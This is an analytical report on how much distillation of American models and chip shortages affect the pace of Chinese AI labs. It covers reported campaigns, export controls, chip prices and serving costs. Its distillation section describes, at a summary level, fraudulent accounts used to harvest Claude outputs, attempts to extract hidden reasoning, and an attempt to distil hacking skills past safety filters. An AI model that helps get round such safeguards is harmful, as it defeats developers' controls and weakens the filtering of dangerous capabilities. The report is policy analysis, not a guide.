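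A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the original form of distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger one (the teacher). Outsiders can't do this with the leading American models, because the API, through which customers' software sends requests to a model, doesn't return the probabilities they would need. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that developers instead collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them.

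CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses of a teacher model: writing practice problems with solutions, spelling out its reasoning step by step, removing errors from training data, and acting as a judge in reinforcement learning. Simple software can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still does everything it should after translation into another programming language.

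Without a teacher model, a laboratory needs a lot of money or compute to produce good training examples. It might pay experts to write solutions, or have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the few successes. Lambert regards API access as a way to get more compute without owning chips, and thinks it is much easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of them.

Distillation helps less with reinforcement learning itself. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute, so the lab still needs chips. A teacher's answers can also unexpectedly make a student worse. But a student can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus well.

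### What American companies have reported

OpenAI began privately raising concerns soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). That April, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and that R1 resembled those models in its reasoning and phrasing. The resemblance is weak evidence, since a model can also pick up another's phrasing from text posted online.

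Anthropic has published far more numbers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger figures.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
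|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude. It says MiniMax resells access to American models through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' conversations.

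Not all of these exchanges became training data. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work, which also reduced the load on their own chips. Alibaba also used Claude to help with research on model design. But the totals leave out any exchanges Anthropic failed to detect and anything the laboratories took from other American models.

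Anthropic has a commercial stake and also campaigns for export controls. Its February post argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, but OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract hidden reasoning from its models. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users and linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI did not say how many requests succeeded.

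Chinese documents offer evidence that doesn't depend on American companies. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes one example, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train a Qwen model. The documents mainly concern smaller models, so they show that the practice is common but don't establish how much China's flagship models depend on it.

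Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Chinese officials made a similar argument to American officials in July, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

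Distillation is a normal technique. Lambert's institute used it to build its open model, Olmo 3, and Anthropic calls it legitimate when a developer has permission. The American companies object to the fake accounts and to rivals using their models' outputs to build competing products. Distillation's effect on the pace of Chinese AI depends on how much the Chinese laboratories gained from it, with or without permission.

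### How much distillation contributes

Nobody has measured how many months distillation saves. CNAS points out that a direct test would require training the same model twice, once with distilled data and once without, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. Analysts have had to rely instead on the volume of data, the companies' behaviour and patterns in test scores.

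Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which makes Anthropic's February total 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even a third of this total would be orders of magnitude larger than the estimated 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, but a third would be only about 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the larger volumes could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but did not consider distillation "a crucial factor".

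He wrote that before the September figures came out. The exchanges in the table add up to 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total, and DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is 80 times its earlier one. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's exchanges alone would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, compared with the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro. The amount of useful data is probably much smaller, because much of each exchange in long programming tasks is text the customer sent.

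Generating the answers takes little compute compared with training. If the teacher had 100 billion active parameters, an illustrative figure, generating 3.8 trillion tokens would take about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, or 8 percent of the compute used to pre-train V4 Pro. The answers are valuable mainly because Anthropic had already spent much more compute on training and research.

CNAS argues that well-run companies would not put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That is reasonable, but an inexpensive technique can be worthwhile even if it contributes little. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only a little. He calls K3 "somewhat distilled" but attributes many of its gains to its size, and says distillation is far from a full explanation. He also notes that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend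 line. Distillation could still have contributed a lot, since it may also have helped the earlier models on that line.

The dates count against some of the stronger claims about distillation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5 in April, before the large campaign that Anthropic reported in July. Distillation from Claude therefore probably did little for V4, though DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's models. That campaign could have contributed to V4 Pro's August update, which scored six points higher on Epoch AI's index.

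In K3's case, The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. But the only distillation case involving Fable or Mythos in Anthropic's September report is an attempt on Fable by Z.ai. The campaign OpenAI detected peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3 came out. Moonshot's millions of exchanges with Anthropic's older Opus models are a more likely source for K3.

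If distillation doubles what Chinese laboratories get out of their training compute, the delay formula implies that losing it would add roughly two to three months to the gap. Losing both distillation and American chips would lengthen a six-month gap to 12 months, the minimum Anthropic predicts, only if the two together now multiply Chinese effective compute by a factor of about 4 to 5.5.

### What the cyber tests show

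The Decoder treats K3's weak results on hacking tests as support for the distillation allegations, since Anthropic's filters keep most hacking material out of Claude's answers. The British and American testers had switched off the American models' filters, so they measured skills in those models that a distiller could hardly have copied.

The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath as well, and safety filters don't block mathematics. Moonshot may also have put little effort into training K3 to hack. Chinese models do well on programming tests and less well on abstract puzzles, and CNAS says this too could come from either distillation or the laboratories' priorities.

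Anthropic's own research also weakens the argument. The company says that a model trained on exchanges with a frontier model can gain dangerous hacking skills even if those exchanges contain little about hacking, because general reasoning carries over. If this effect is strong, a lack of hacking examples would not explain K3's low scores, but Anthropic has not published figures showing how strong it is.

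Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, may be a better test. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to distil hacking skills from Fable because the filters made its attempts less effective, and that it turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model before releasing GLM-5.3. If distilling from those models worked, GLM-5.3 should have improved more on hacking than on skills that Z.ai did not target.

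Kratsios has also argued that distillation makes Chinese models look better than they are. According to ASIS International, he wrote in his April memo that distilled products seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, distillation narrows the measured gap between Chinese and American models more than the real one.

### Following a known path

Chinese laboratories also learn a great deal from American ones without using their models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, for example, showed every competitor that the approach worked. A follower can read published papers, use open code and save compute by skipping experiments others have already done.

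American compute contributes to Chinese progress in this way too, because American laboratories pay for many of the experiments. Blocking accounts wouldn't stop this. American companies would have to keep more of their methods secret, and even then competitors can see from a released model what is possible.

Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. A reader of Lambert's article pointed out that Anthropic's developers can use what Chinese laboratories publish. Open publication also helps Chinese companies learn from one another. CNAS warns that once one Chinese company has learned skills from an American model, others can distil that company's open model without contacting an American company. Blocking most Chinese laboratories might therefore achieve little if one still got through.

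### What would happen if access tightened

If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distilling American models, their progress should slow once American companies block distillation and the laboratories have used up the data they already have. If they mostly follow known directions and published methods, the gap between Chinese and American models should stay about the same.

Anthropic has made distillation harder. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and users whose activity looks suspicious may have to prove their identity. On its newest models, Anthropic also prevents an account from reusing reasoning that an unconnected account generated. The company says early evidence shows a 90 to 99 percent drop in the data distillers collect, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

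The same article, citing The Information, says that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to GPT-6 Astra and relied heavily on its outputs to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated V4.1 Flash. The claim rests largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published account records or training data to support it. If it is true, K3.1 Pro's strong results in October are not evidence that Moonshot can manage without distillation.

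A fair test would require the leading American companies to tighten access at about the same time, which has partly happened. In July, security researchers extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and Tom's Hardware reports that the same attacks stopped working after the researchers alerted the companies. But OpenAI still has to extend its protections to models that run on partners' systems, and a model's ordinary answers remain useful for training even if its reasoning stays hidden. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to block distillation completely while companies sell access through APIs.

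US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July over covert distillation that amounts to theft. The House committee wants the Commerce Department to consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies.

The time Chinese laboratories take to match Mythos Preview could show how quickly they progress without distilling a particular model, since the public never had access to it and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil it. But Fable 5 is publicly available and scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, so laboratories could distil many of the same skills from it. The main exception is hacking, which Fable 5's filters restrict. The time Chinese models take to match Mythos Preview at hacking should therefore be a better measure of unaided progress than the time they take to match its overall score.

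If the gap widens in 2027, the cause may be hard to identify, because the November 2026 rule on rented chips came soon after Anthropic's new safeguards. If the cause is less distillation, the effect should appear first in programming and other agentic work, the skills that Chinese laboratories tried hardest to extract, and Alibaba should suffer more than Xiaomi, which used Claude far less. If the cause is fewer chips, laboratories that rented heavily abroad should suffer most, and large new base models should be delayed even if the laboratories have plenty of distilled data.

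## Where do Chinese laboratories run short, and is the cause chips or money?

Shortages in China are most visible when laboratories serve users. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two days of demand had brought it "close to the limits of our current capacity". Existing subscribers kept their access, but many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. In October Moonshot apologised for again limiting usage after it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

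DeepSeek began restricting its chatbot in mid-November, partly by limiting the length of the documents it could process. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the company was moving computing power to training. No other outlet has confirmed that explanation, but if it is right, DeepSeek did not have enough chips for both training and full chatbot service, and chose to cut the service.

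### What serving users costs

Within weeks, serving a popular model can take as much computation as training it did. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token a user sends or receives, compared with about six per token in training. Serving therefore matches pre-training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, which is about 100 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

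In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimated from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its business and API customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. If they all used V4 Pro, they would use 100 trillion tokens in ten days to a month. The actual computing load is lower because the much smaller V4 Flash handles about 70 percent of the company's agentic traffic and DeepSeek can reuse stored calculations when customers send the same text again.

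The title of Cunningham's analysis refers to a transcript, leaked in July, of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and the English versions are translations of an unofficial Chinese text. Bloomberg reported that Liang paused a further funding round in frustration at the leak, which suggests that the meeting took place but doesn't show that the wording is accurate.

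In the transcript, Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. The allocation is about 1 percent of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Cunningham calculated that DeepSeek's 16,000 chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with V4 Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with V4 Pro. If 70 percent of the tokens went to Flash and the rest to Pro, they could process about 6 to 10 trillion a day. That would probably be enough to serve DeepSeek's paying customers, but at the top of the demand estimate it would leave no capacity for the free chatbot.

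Chinese laboratories can leave some of the work of serving users to others by publishing their models. When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer needs no chips to serve it. However, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that DeepSeek gets no revenue from such installations, so its income from businesses must come from those that pay to use its API. A laboratory that lacks the chips to serve users therefore loses revenue that it could have spent on more chips.

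The shortage is also uneven. The day after Moonshot announced its pause, Tencent extended a free trial of its Hy3 model to 5 August. Tencent may have accepted a strain on its chips to win users, but a company with no spare capacity would be unlikely to give its service away while a competitor was turning customers down. Liang told investors that China spreads its resources thin because it has far too many companies building foundation models, whereas the United States has perhaps three. Some of the shortage at individual laboratories may therefore come from how China divides its chips among them.

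### Experiments

Alibaba's researchers have described the opposite choice to DeepSeek's, which is to serve customers with computing power that could have gone to research. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, spoke at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power and were putting huge amounts of it into next-generation research. He said Chinese developers were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took most of their compute. ChinaTalk's April estimate supports that last point, putting the share used to serve users at more than three quarters of the compute Chinese models needed.

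The speakers estimated a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai, added that the gap "may in fact be widening", because American companies keep many of their models unreleased. Outsiders cannot test those models, so Tang's argument offers little evidence about whether chips are the cause.

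Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought the leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He said researchers in China already got as much as possible out of few chips but were unwilling to take risks on a new paradigm. If Yao is right, more chips alone would not produce bolder research. But the chip shortage and the reluctance to take risks are connected, because a laboratory with little compute to spare has more to lose when a risky experiment fails.

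Liang's answers to investors are the best evidence that research doesn't depend heavily on chips. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), he says that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. This agrees with Barnett's finding that about half of a sample of training innovations would have been possible with eight H100s. But according to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's researchers can spend about half their time on their own projects, and the company's support for those projects depends on whether compute is available. Researchers may need few chips to find an idea but many more to test it in a large model.

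Liang also attributes DeepSeek's weakness in post-training mainly to a lack of high-quality labelled data. In one answer he says that time, rather than money or chips, limits how fast DeepSeek can collect it. In another he says that DeepSeek cannot afford to match American spending on labelling, and that half of its core researchers now label data themselves. Either way, more chips would not quickly fix the shortage, although a laboratory with more compute could use models to generate and check more of the data.

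### Training runs

Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research, and especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of compute shortages. This is the most direct testimony that shortages affect the pace of Chinese AI, but the engineers were anonymous, and the article doesn't specify how long the delays were or which models they affected. Any delays at Moonshot did not stop it from releasing K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro within ten months. DeepSeek took 16 months to go from V3 to V4, but its failed attempt to train on Ascends may account for some of that time.

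A final training run is often feasible even on poor chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as the pre-training of DeepSeek's flagship, V4 Pro. He infers from Meituan's description of the chips' memory that they were of the same class as Huawei's old 910B, and that the run would have taken about 33 days. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and outsiders cannot verify how smoothly the training went. But if Meituan's account is accurate, a company outside the leading group of laboratories found enough domestic chips for a run of roughly V4 Pro's size.

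Better models take longer to train. Cunningham puts Kimi K3's pre-training at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the range in the earlier comparison of training runs because he assumes more training text. He calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's new 950DTs could complete this training in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on how well the cluster worked. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically finish in five days. By his central estimate, DeepSeek's allocation of 16,000 950DTs would need about five months.

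The allocation is also worth much less for training than Liang's comparison suggests. Four Ascends to one Blackwell is a reasonable ratio for inference, but Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much training performance as an Ascend 950DT. By that estimate, 16,000 Ascends are equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s for a large training run. Liang apparently did not plan to rely on them for training yet. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for training in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

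### How far to trust the complaints

Lin works in an industry that hopes for looser American rules, and a research leader can also use a shortage to explain why his models trail. Liang, by contrast, was asking investors for money and had reason to assure them that chips would not hold DeepSeek back, so his admission that Huawei had given larger internet companies more chips is fairly credible.

Huawei, a chip supplier, has the opposite incentive, because it benefits if Chinese customers believe that it can replace Nvidia. In November 2025, its founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted an oversupply of computing power, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). Ren was talking about a coming era, so the shortages of 2026 neither refute nor support his prediction.

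Moonshot's pause in July may only show that the company underestimated demand. American developers also limit usage of their popular models, and no company can install thousands of chips in the two days it takes a new model to become famous. Underestimated demand is a less likely explanation for Moonshot's October limits, because the company had had three months to prepare.

DeepSeek's chatbot limits are also ambiguous. Liang told investors that the company had considered closing its consumer products in 2025 because it put so little effort into them. Such a company would lose little by restricting a free chatbot, so it might do so even in a mild shortage. But it would gain nothing by annoying users if it had idle chips it could use for training instead.

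### What buyers pay

Prices also point to a shortage. Semafor reported in spring 2026 that the price of some Nvidia B300 servers in China had doubled to nearly $1 million after a crackdown on smuggling. These servers usually hold eight chips, so the price is nearly $125,000 per chip, about three times Epoch AI's rough figure of $40,000. This comparison overstates the premium because the server price also covers processors, memory and networking.

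Prices for Chinese chips rose as well. The figures in the table come from Reuters by way of TrendForce, except those for the B300.

| Product | Earlier price | Later price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 server | About $500,000 | Nearly $1 million (spring 2026) | About 100% |
| Ascend 950PR | 60,000 yuan (start of 2026) | Over 80,000 yuan (September) | About a third |
| Ascend 910C board | 90,000 yuan (start of 2026) | Over 110,000 yuan (September) | Over a fifth |
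| Ascend 950DT | Varied by contract (July) | Over 250,000 yuan (September) | 20–50% |
| Cambricon 690 | Not published (July) | Not published (September) | 20–30% |

Scarce chips only partly explain the higher prices. Chinese chipmakers buy some of their high-bandwidth memory on the grey market, typically at several times what buyers elsewhere pay, and pass the cost on. The 910C helps separate the effect of scarcity from that of memory costs. By Epoch AI's estimate, about two thirds of the 910Cs that Huawei makes in 2026 use memory that Samsung shipped before the export controls took full effect, so the cost of that memory should not have risen. Huawei may be charging what it would cost to replace the memory, but buyers were willing to pay over a fifth more for an ageing chip, which suggests that they had few alternatives.

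### Could Chinese companies afford more chips?

Differences in spending alone could explain the whole compute gap, even without export controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each and nine times Alibaba's yearly average. If every dollar bought the same computing power and the ninefold difference carried over to training runs, the delay formula would put Alibaba eight to ten months behind at the middle rates of progress. The best Chinese models were closer than that for most of 2026. The comparison is rough because most of these companies rent much of their capacity to customers and some are not at the frontier.

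However, companies don't budget for chips that nobody will sell them. The 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba tried to buy for Southeast Asian data centres would have cost about $34 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, nearly two thirds of Alibaba's three-year plan. The two companies evidently expected to find the money, but Washington did not approve the purchases. American controls are not the only reason that companies with money could not buy, because Beijing has restricted purchases too. eWeek reported in January that it had urged some companies to pause H200 orders and use domestic chips instead.

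ByteDance also has trouble getting enough Chinese chips. Iluvatar CoreX, one of its smaller suppliers, doubled its shipments to ByteDance in 2026, which required handing over chips it had meant to use itself. ByteDance's extra spending therefore bought it a larger share of a limited supply, at least partly by diverting chips from another user.

DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round in 2026, and Liang put in 40 percent of it himself. Its 16,000 Ascends would have cost 4 billion yuan, or 8 percent of the money, even at 250,000 yuan each, the later price of a 950DT. Lack of cash doesn't explain the size of the allocation. Liang's explanation to investors was that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware.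 It has since made plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, ten times the earlier allocation.

Start-ups had less money until recently, and Chan blames limited capital as well as export controls for their lack of compute. But Moonshot's latest funding round reached $3.5 billion that summer and drew more money than the company sought. Using Cunningham's estimate of K3's size, pre-training would cost about $40 million at $2 per H100-hour and 35 percent of peak speed. If the final run took a fifth of the compute used to develop the model, the whole programme would cost about $200 million, which Moonshot could pay many times over. Serving users is the larger expense. Even Ryan Fedasiuk, who argued in July that China had caught up, expects Moonshot to need billions of dollars' worth of chips and energy to serve K3 to millions of people.

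Chips and money are also hard to separate because a shortage of one worsens a shortage of the other. If Moonshot spent its entire $3.5 billion on B300 servers at $1 million each, it would get 28,000 chips, half as many as at the price before the crackdown. The export controls therefore work partly like a tax, and a company that says it cannot afford enough compute may be describing their effect. The controls can also discourage lenders. After the November rule, for example, bankers began reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips for ByteDance's use.

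Access to chips was the main limit on the large internet companies in 2026. Start-ups were probably limited by both money and access to chips at first, and increasingly by access once investors had given them billions. This supports the denial view of what caused the shortage, but the effect on Chinese models also depends on what the laboratories cut.

### What laboratories cut first

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve users, 32 for experiments and other development work, and 8 for the final training run for its next flagship model. It then loses 20 units. Cancelling the final run would make up only 8 of the lost units and leave the company without that model. If it protects its users and the final run, it has to cut experiments and other development work by more than 60 percent. If it protects development and the final run, it has to cut service by a third.

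Alibaba, which has cloud customers to keep, appears to have let users take compute from research, while DeepSeek did the reverse in November. Moonshot turned customers away, though nobody outside the company knows how much compute it kept for research at the time. No laboratory is known to have abandoned a flagship training run for lack of chips in any of these cases. A chip shortage therefore seems to slow service first at laboratories that put research ahead of customers, and to slow experiments first at the others. The final training run suffers later, if the laboratory has tested fewer ideas or has to wait longer for a large cluster.

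The abundance view predicted that shortages would mainly affect service to customers while frontier training went ahead, which is the pattern outsiders can most easily see. Lin's account of research losing out to daily demand and the engineers' account of slower releases fit the denial view better. Benchmarks do not measure how many customers a laboratory has turned away, and missed experiments may take a year or more to show up in a weaker model. The capability gap could therefore hold steady for some time during a serious chip shortage.

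## What happened when the supply of chips changed?

A chip shortage can take a year or more to show up in benchmarks, so the earliest supply changes have the most results to examine. The US government made most of the changes in the table, but the Chinese government also kept chips out, and smuggling continued throughout.

| Date | What changed | What Chinese developers could still use |
|---|---|---|
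| October 2022 | The US bars the A100 and H100 | The A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | The US bars the A800 and H800 | The H20, and chips they already owned |
| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold as a separate part | Chips that Huawei makes with stockpiled Samsung memory |
| April 2025 | The US stops sales of the H20 | Rented chips abroad and Chinese chips |
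| July 2025 | The US agrees to license the H20 again, but Beijing discourages purchases | Mostly the same |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The US allows sales of the H200, but Beijing blocks imports | Mostly the same |
| August 2026 | Beijing lets in about 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent | These H200s as well |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops licensed sales to China, and the US restricts remote access | Chinese chips, and foreign chips already in China |

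### The first two rounds, 2022 and 2023

In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He did not say how many months of lead in AI that should produce.

The October 2022 rule barred a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so it did not cover the A800 and H800. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them over the next year. By ChinaTalk's conversion, those chips had about two and a half times the computing power of all the A100s that Chinese customers had bought before the rule. The first controls therefore did not reduce the supply of compute, so they provide no evidence of what a reduction would do.

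The capability gap was widest in May 2024, at 14 months. Inexperience with very large models explains this delay at least as well as a chip shortage caused by the 2022 rule. Chinese laboratories had just matched GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, before the rule existed. They also spent much of the intervening time buying more compute than ever.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department replaced the limit on link speed with two measures, according to Mondaq. The first is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bits per operation. The new limit was 4,800, and the H800 has a TPP of about 15,800. The second is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The controls also covered data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP between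 1,600 and 2,400 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Since neither limit covered memory, it could give the H20 more memory bandwidth than an H100. The rule also extended license requirements to 43 countries to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through intermediaries.

Chinese companies disagreed about how much the new rule would hurt. On an earnings call in November 2023, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company had enough H800s to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. A day later, Alibaba called off the separate listing of its cloud business, saying that the controls might harm that business. Tencent kept releasing Hunyuan models, though none has been among the Chinese record-holders since 2025. Alibaba's cloud business grew despite the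 controls. In the third quarter of 2026, its AI and cloud revenue was up 53 percent on the year before, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*.

DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, 15 months after the second round, and cut the gap to between one and four months. Kumar and Sahu (2026) write in *From Chips to LLMs* that DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on H800s it had stockpiled before the rules tightened. A supporter of the denial view could conclude that R1 would have come later if Washington had barred the H800 from the start.

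A ban without the H800 loophole probably would not have caused a long delay, because it would have left enough chips in China for a training run the size of V3's. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s. About 6,400 A100s running at 35 percent of their peak speed could have done the same work in the same time. Chinese customers had enough A100s in October 2022 that this would have taken only about 3 percent of them.

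That January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips, unlike earlier models, and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought well-enforced controls could keep China from having it at the same time. By spring 2026 Chinese developers together could use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, but no single laboratory had close to a million.

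### Memory and the H20

The memory controls of December 2024 had little effect at first because Samsung had shipped seven million memory stacks before the deadline. That was enough for 875,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, more than the total number of Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2025.

The memory shortage did not reduce Huawei's output until 2026, roughly when Patel and colleagues had predicted. In May 2026, according to the leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek had received 16,000 Huawei chips, but that he had wanted 200,000 to train a frontier model. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that he expected the constraint to last about three years. If the memory controls slow DeepSeek's models, the effect should therefore be clearest in 2027 or later, more than two years after the rule.

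Chinese buyers expected H20 sales to stop. In January 2025, Reuters reported that US officials were considering restrictions on the chip. By March, according to BusinessLIVE, the Chinese server maker H3C was warning clients that its stock was nearly gone and that the next deliveries would go to stable customers with the most profitable orders. Analysts estimate that about 1 million H20s shipped in 2024. Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million in total by the time sales stopped in April 2025, so they probably bought the last half-million at more than 1.5 times the 2024 pace. Some of this demand came from companies that wanted H20s to run DeepSeek's suddenly popular models.

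When Washington agreed in July to license the H20 again, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China weaker chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. But China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, state media called the chip unsafe and outdated, and the authorities barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

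Chinese progress slowed after the April stop. Between July and December 2025, the best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index rose by only 1.7 points, while the American frontier was gaining about 14 points a year. China's lag grew from under four months to about eight. Over the next seven months, the best Chinese score rose by nearly 11 points and the lag fell to about five months.

This episode comes closest to the pattern the denial view predicts. But the H20 is a poor training chip, so losing it should have affected users before it affected new models. That happened at Tencent, which said in 2025 that it was keeping AI chips for its own use and that the shortage was holding back its cloud business, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. In August 2025 Tencent said it had enough chips for years of training, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*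 (2026). The evidence for the slowdown is the scores of two models, and a difference of 1.7 points is within their margin of error.

The recovery came without the H20, while Chinese companies trained more of their models abroad. That fits the abundance view's prediction that laboratories will switch to another source of chips. It also fits the denial view, because that source supplied better American chips.

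### The H200s that stayed in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The formal policy followed in January. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers, an outside laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff. By mid-May the Commerce Department had approved about ten buyers.

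Both sides forecast the effects of large chip sales. McGuire expected the sales to help Chinese laboratories catch up, and IFP calculated how much they would shrink the American advantage in compute. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

China took very few of the chips. According to Kumar and Sahu, Beijing ordered a block on H200 imports in January 2026 and told companies not to buy the chip unless they had to. In April, Lutnick said that Nvidia had sold none to China. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, after China's state planning agency approved the purchases one by one. In January, the two companies and Alibaba had received approval to buy at least 400,000 H200s, and the deliveries by August were about 5 percent of that total.

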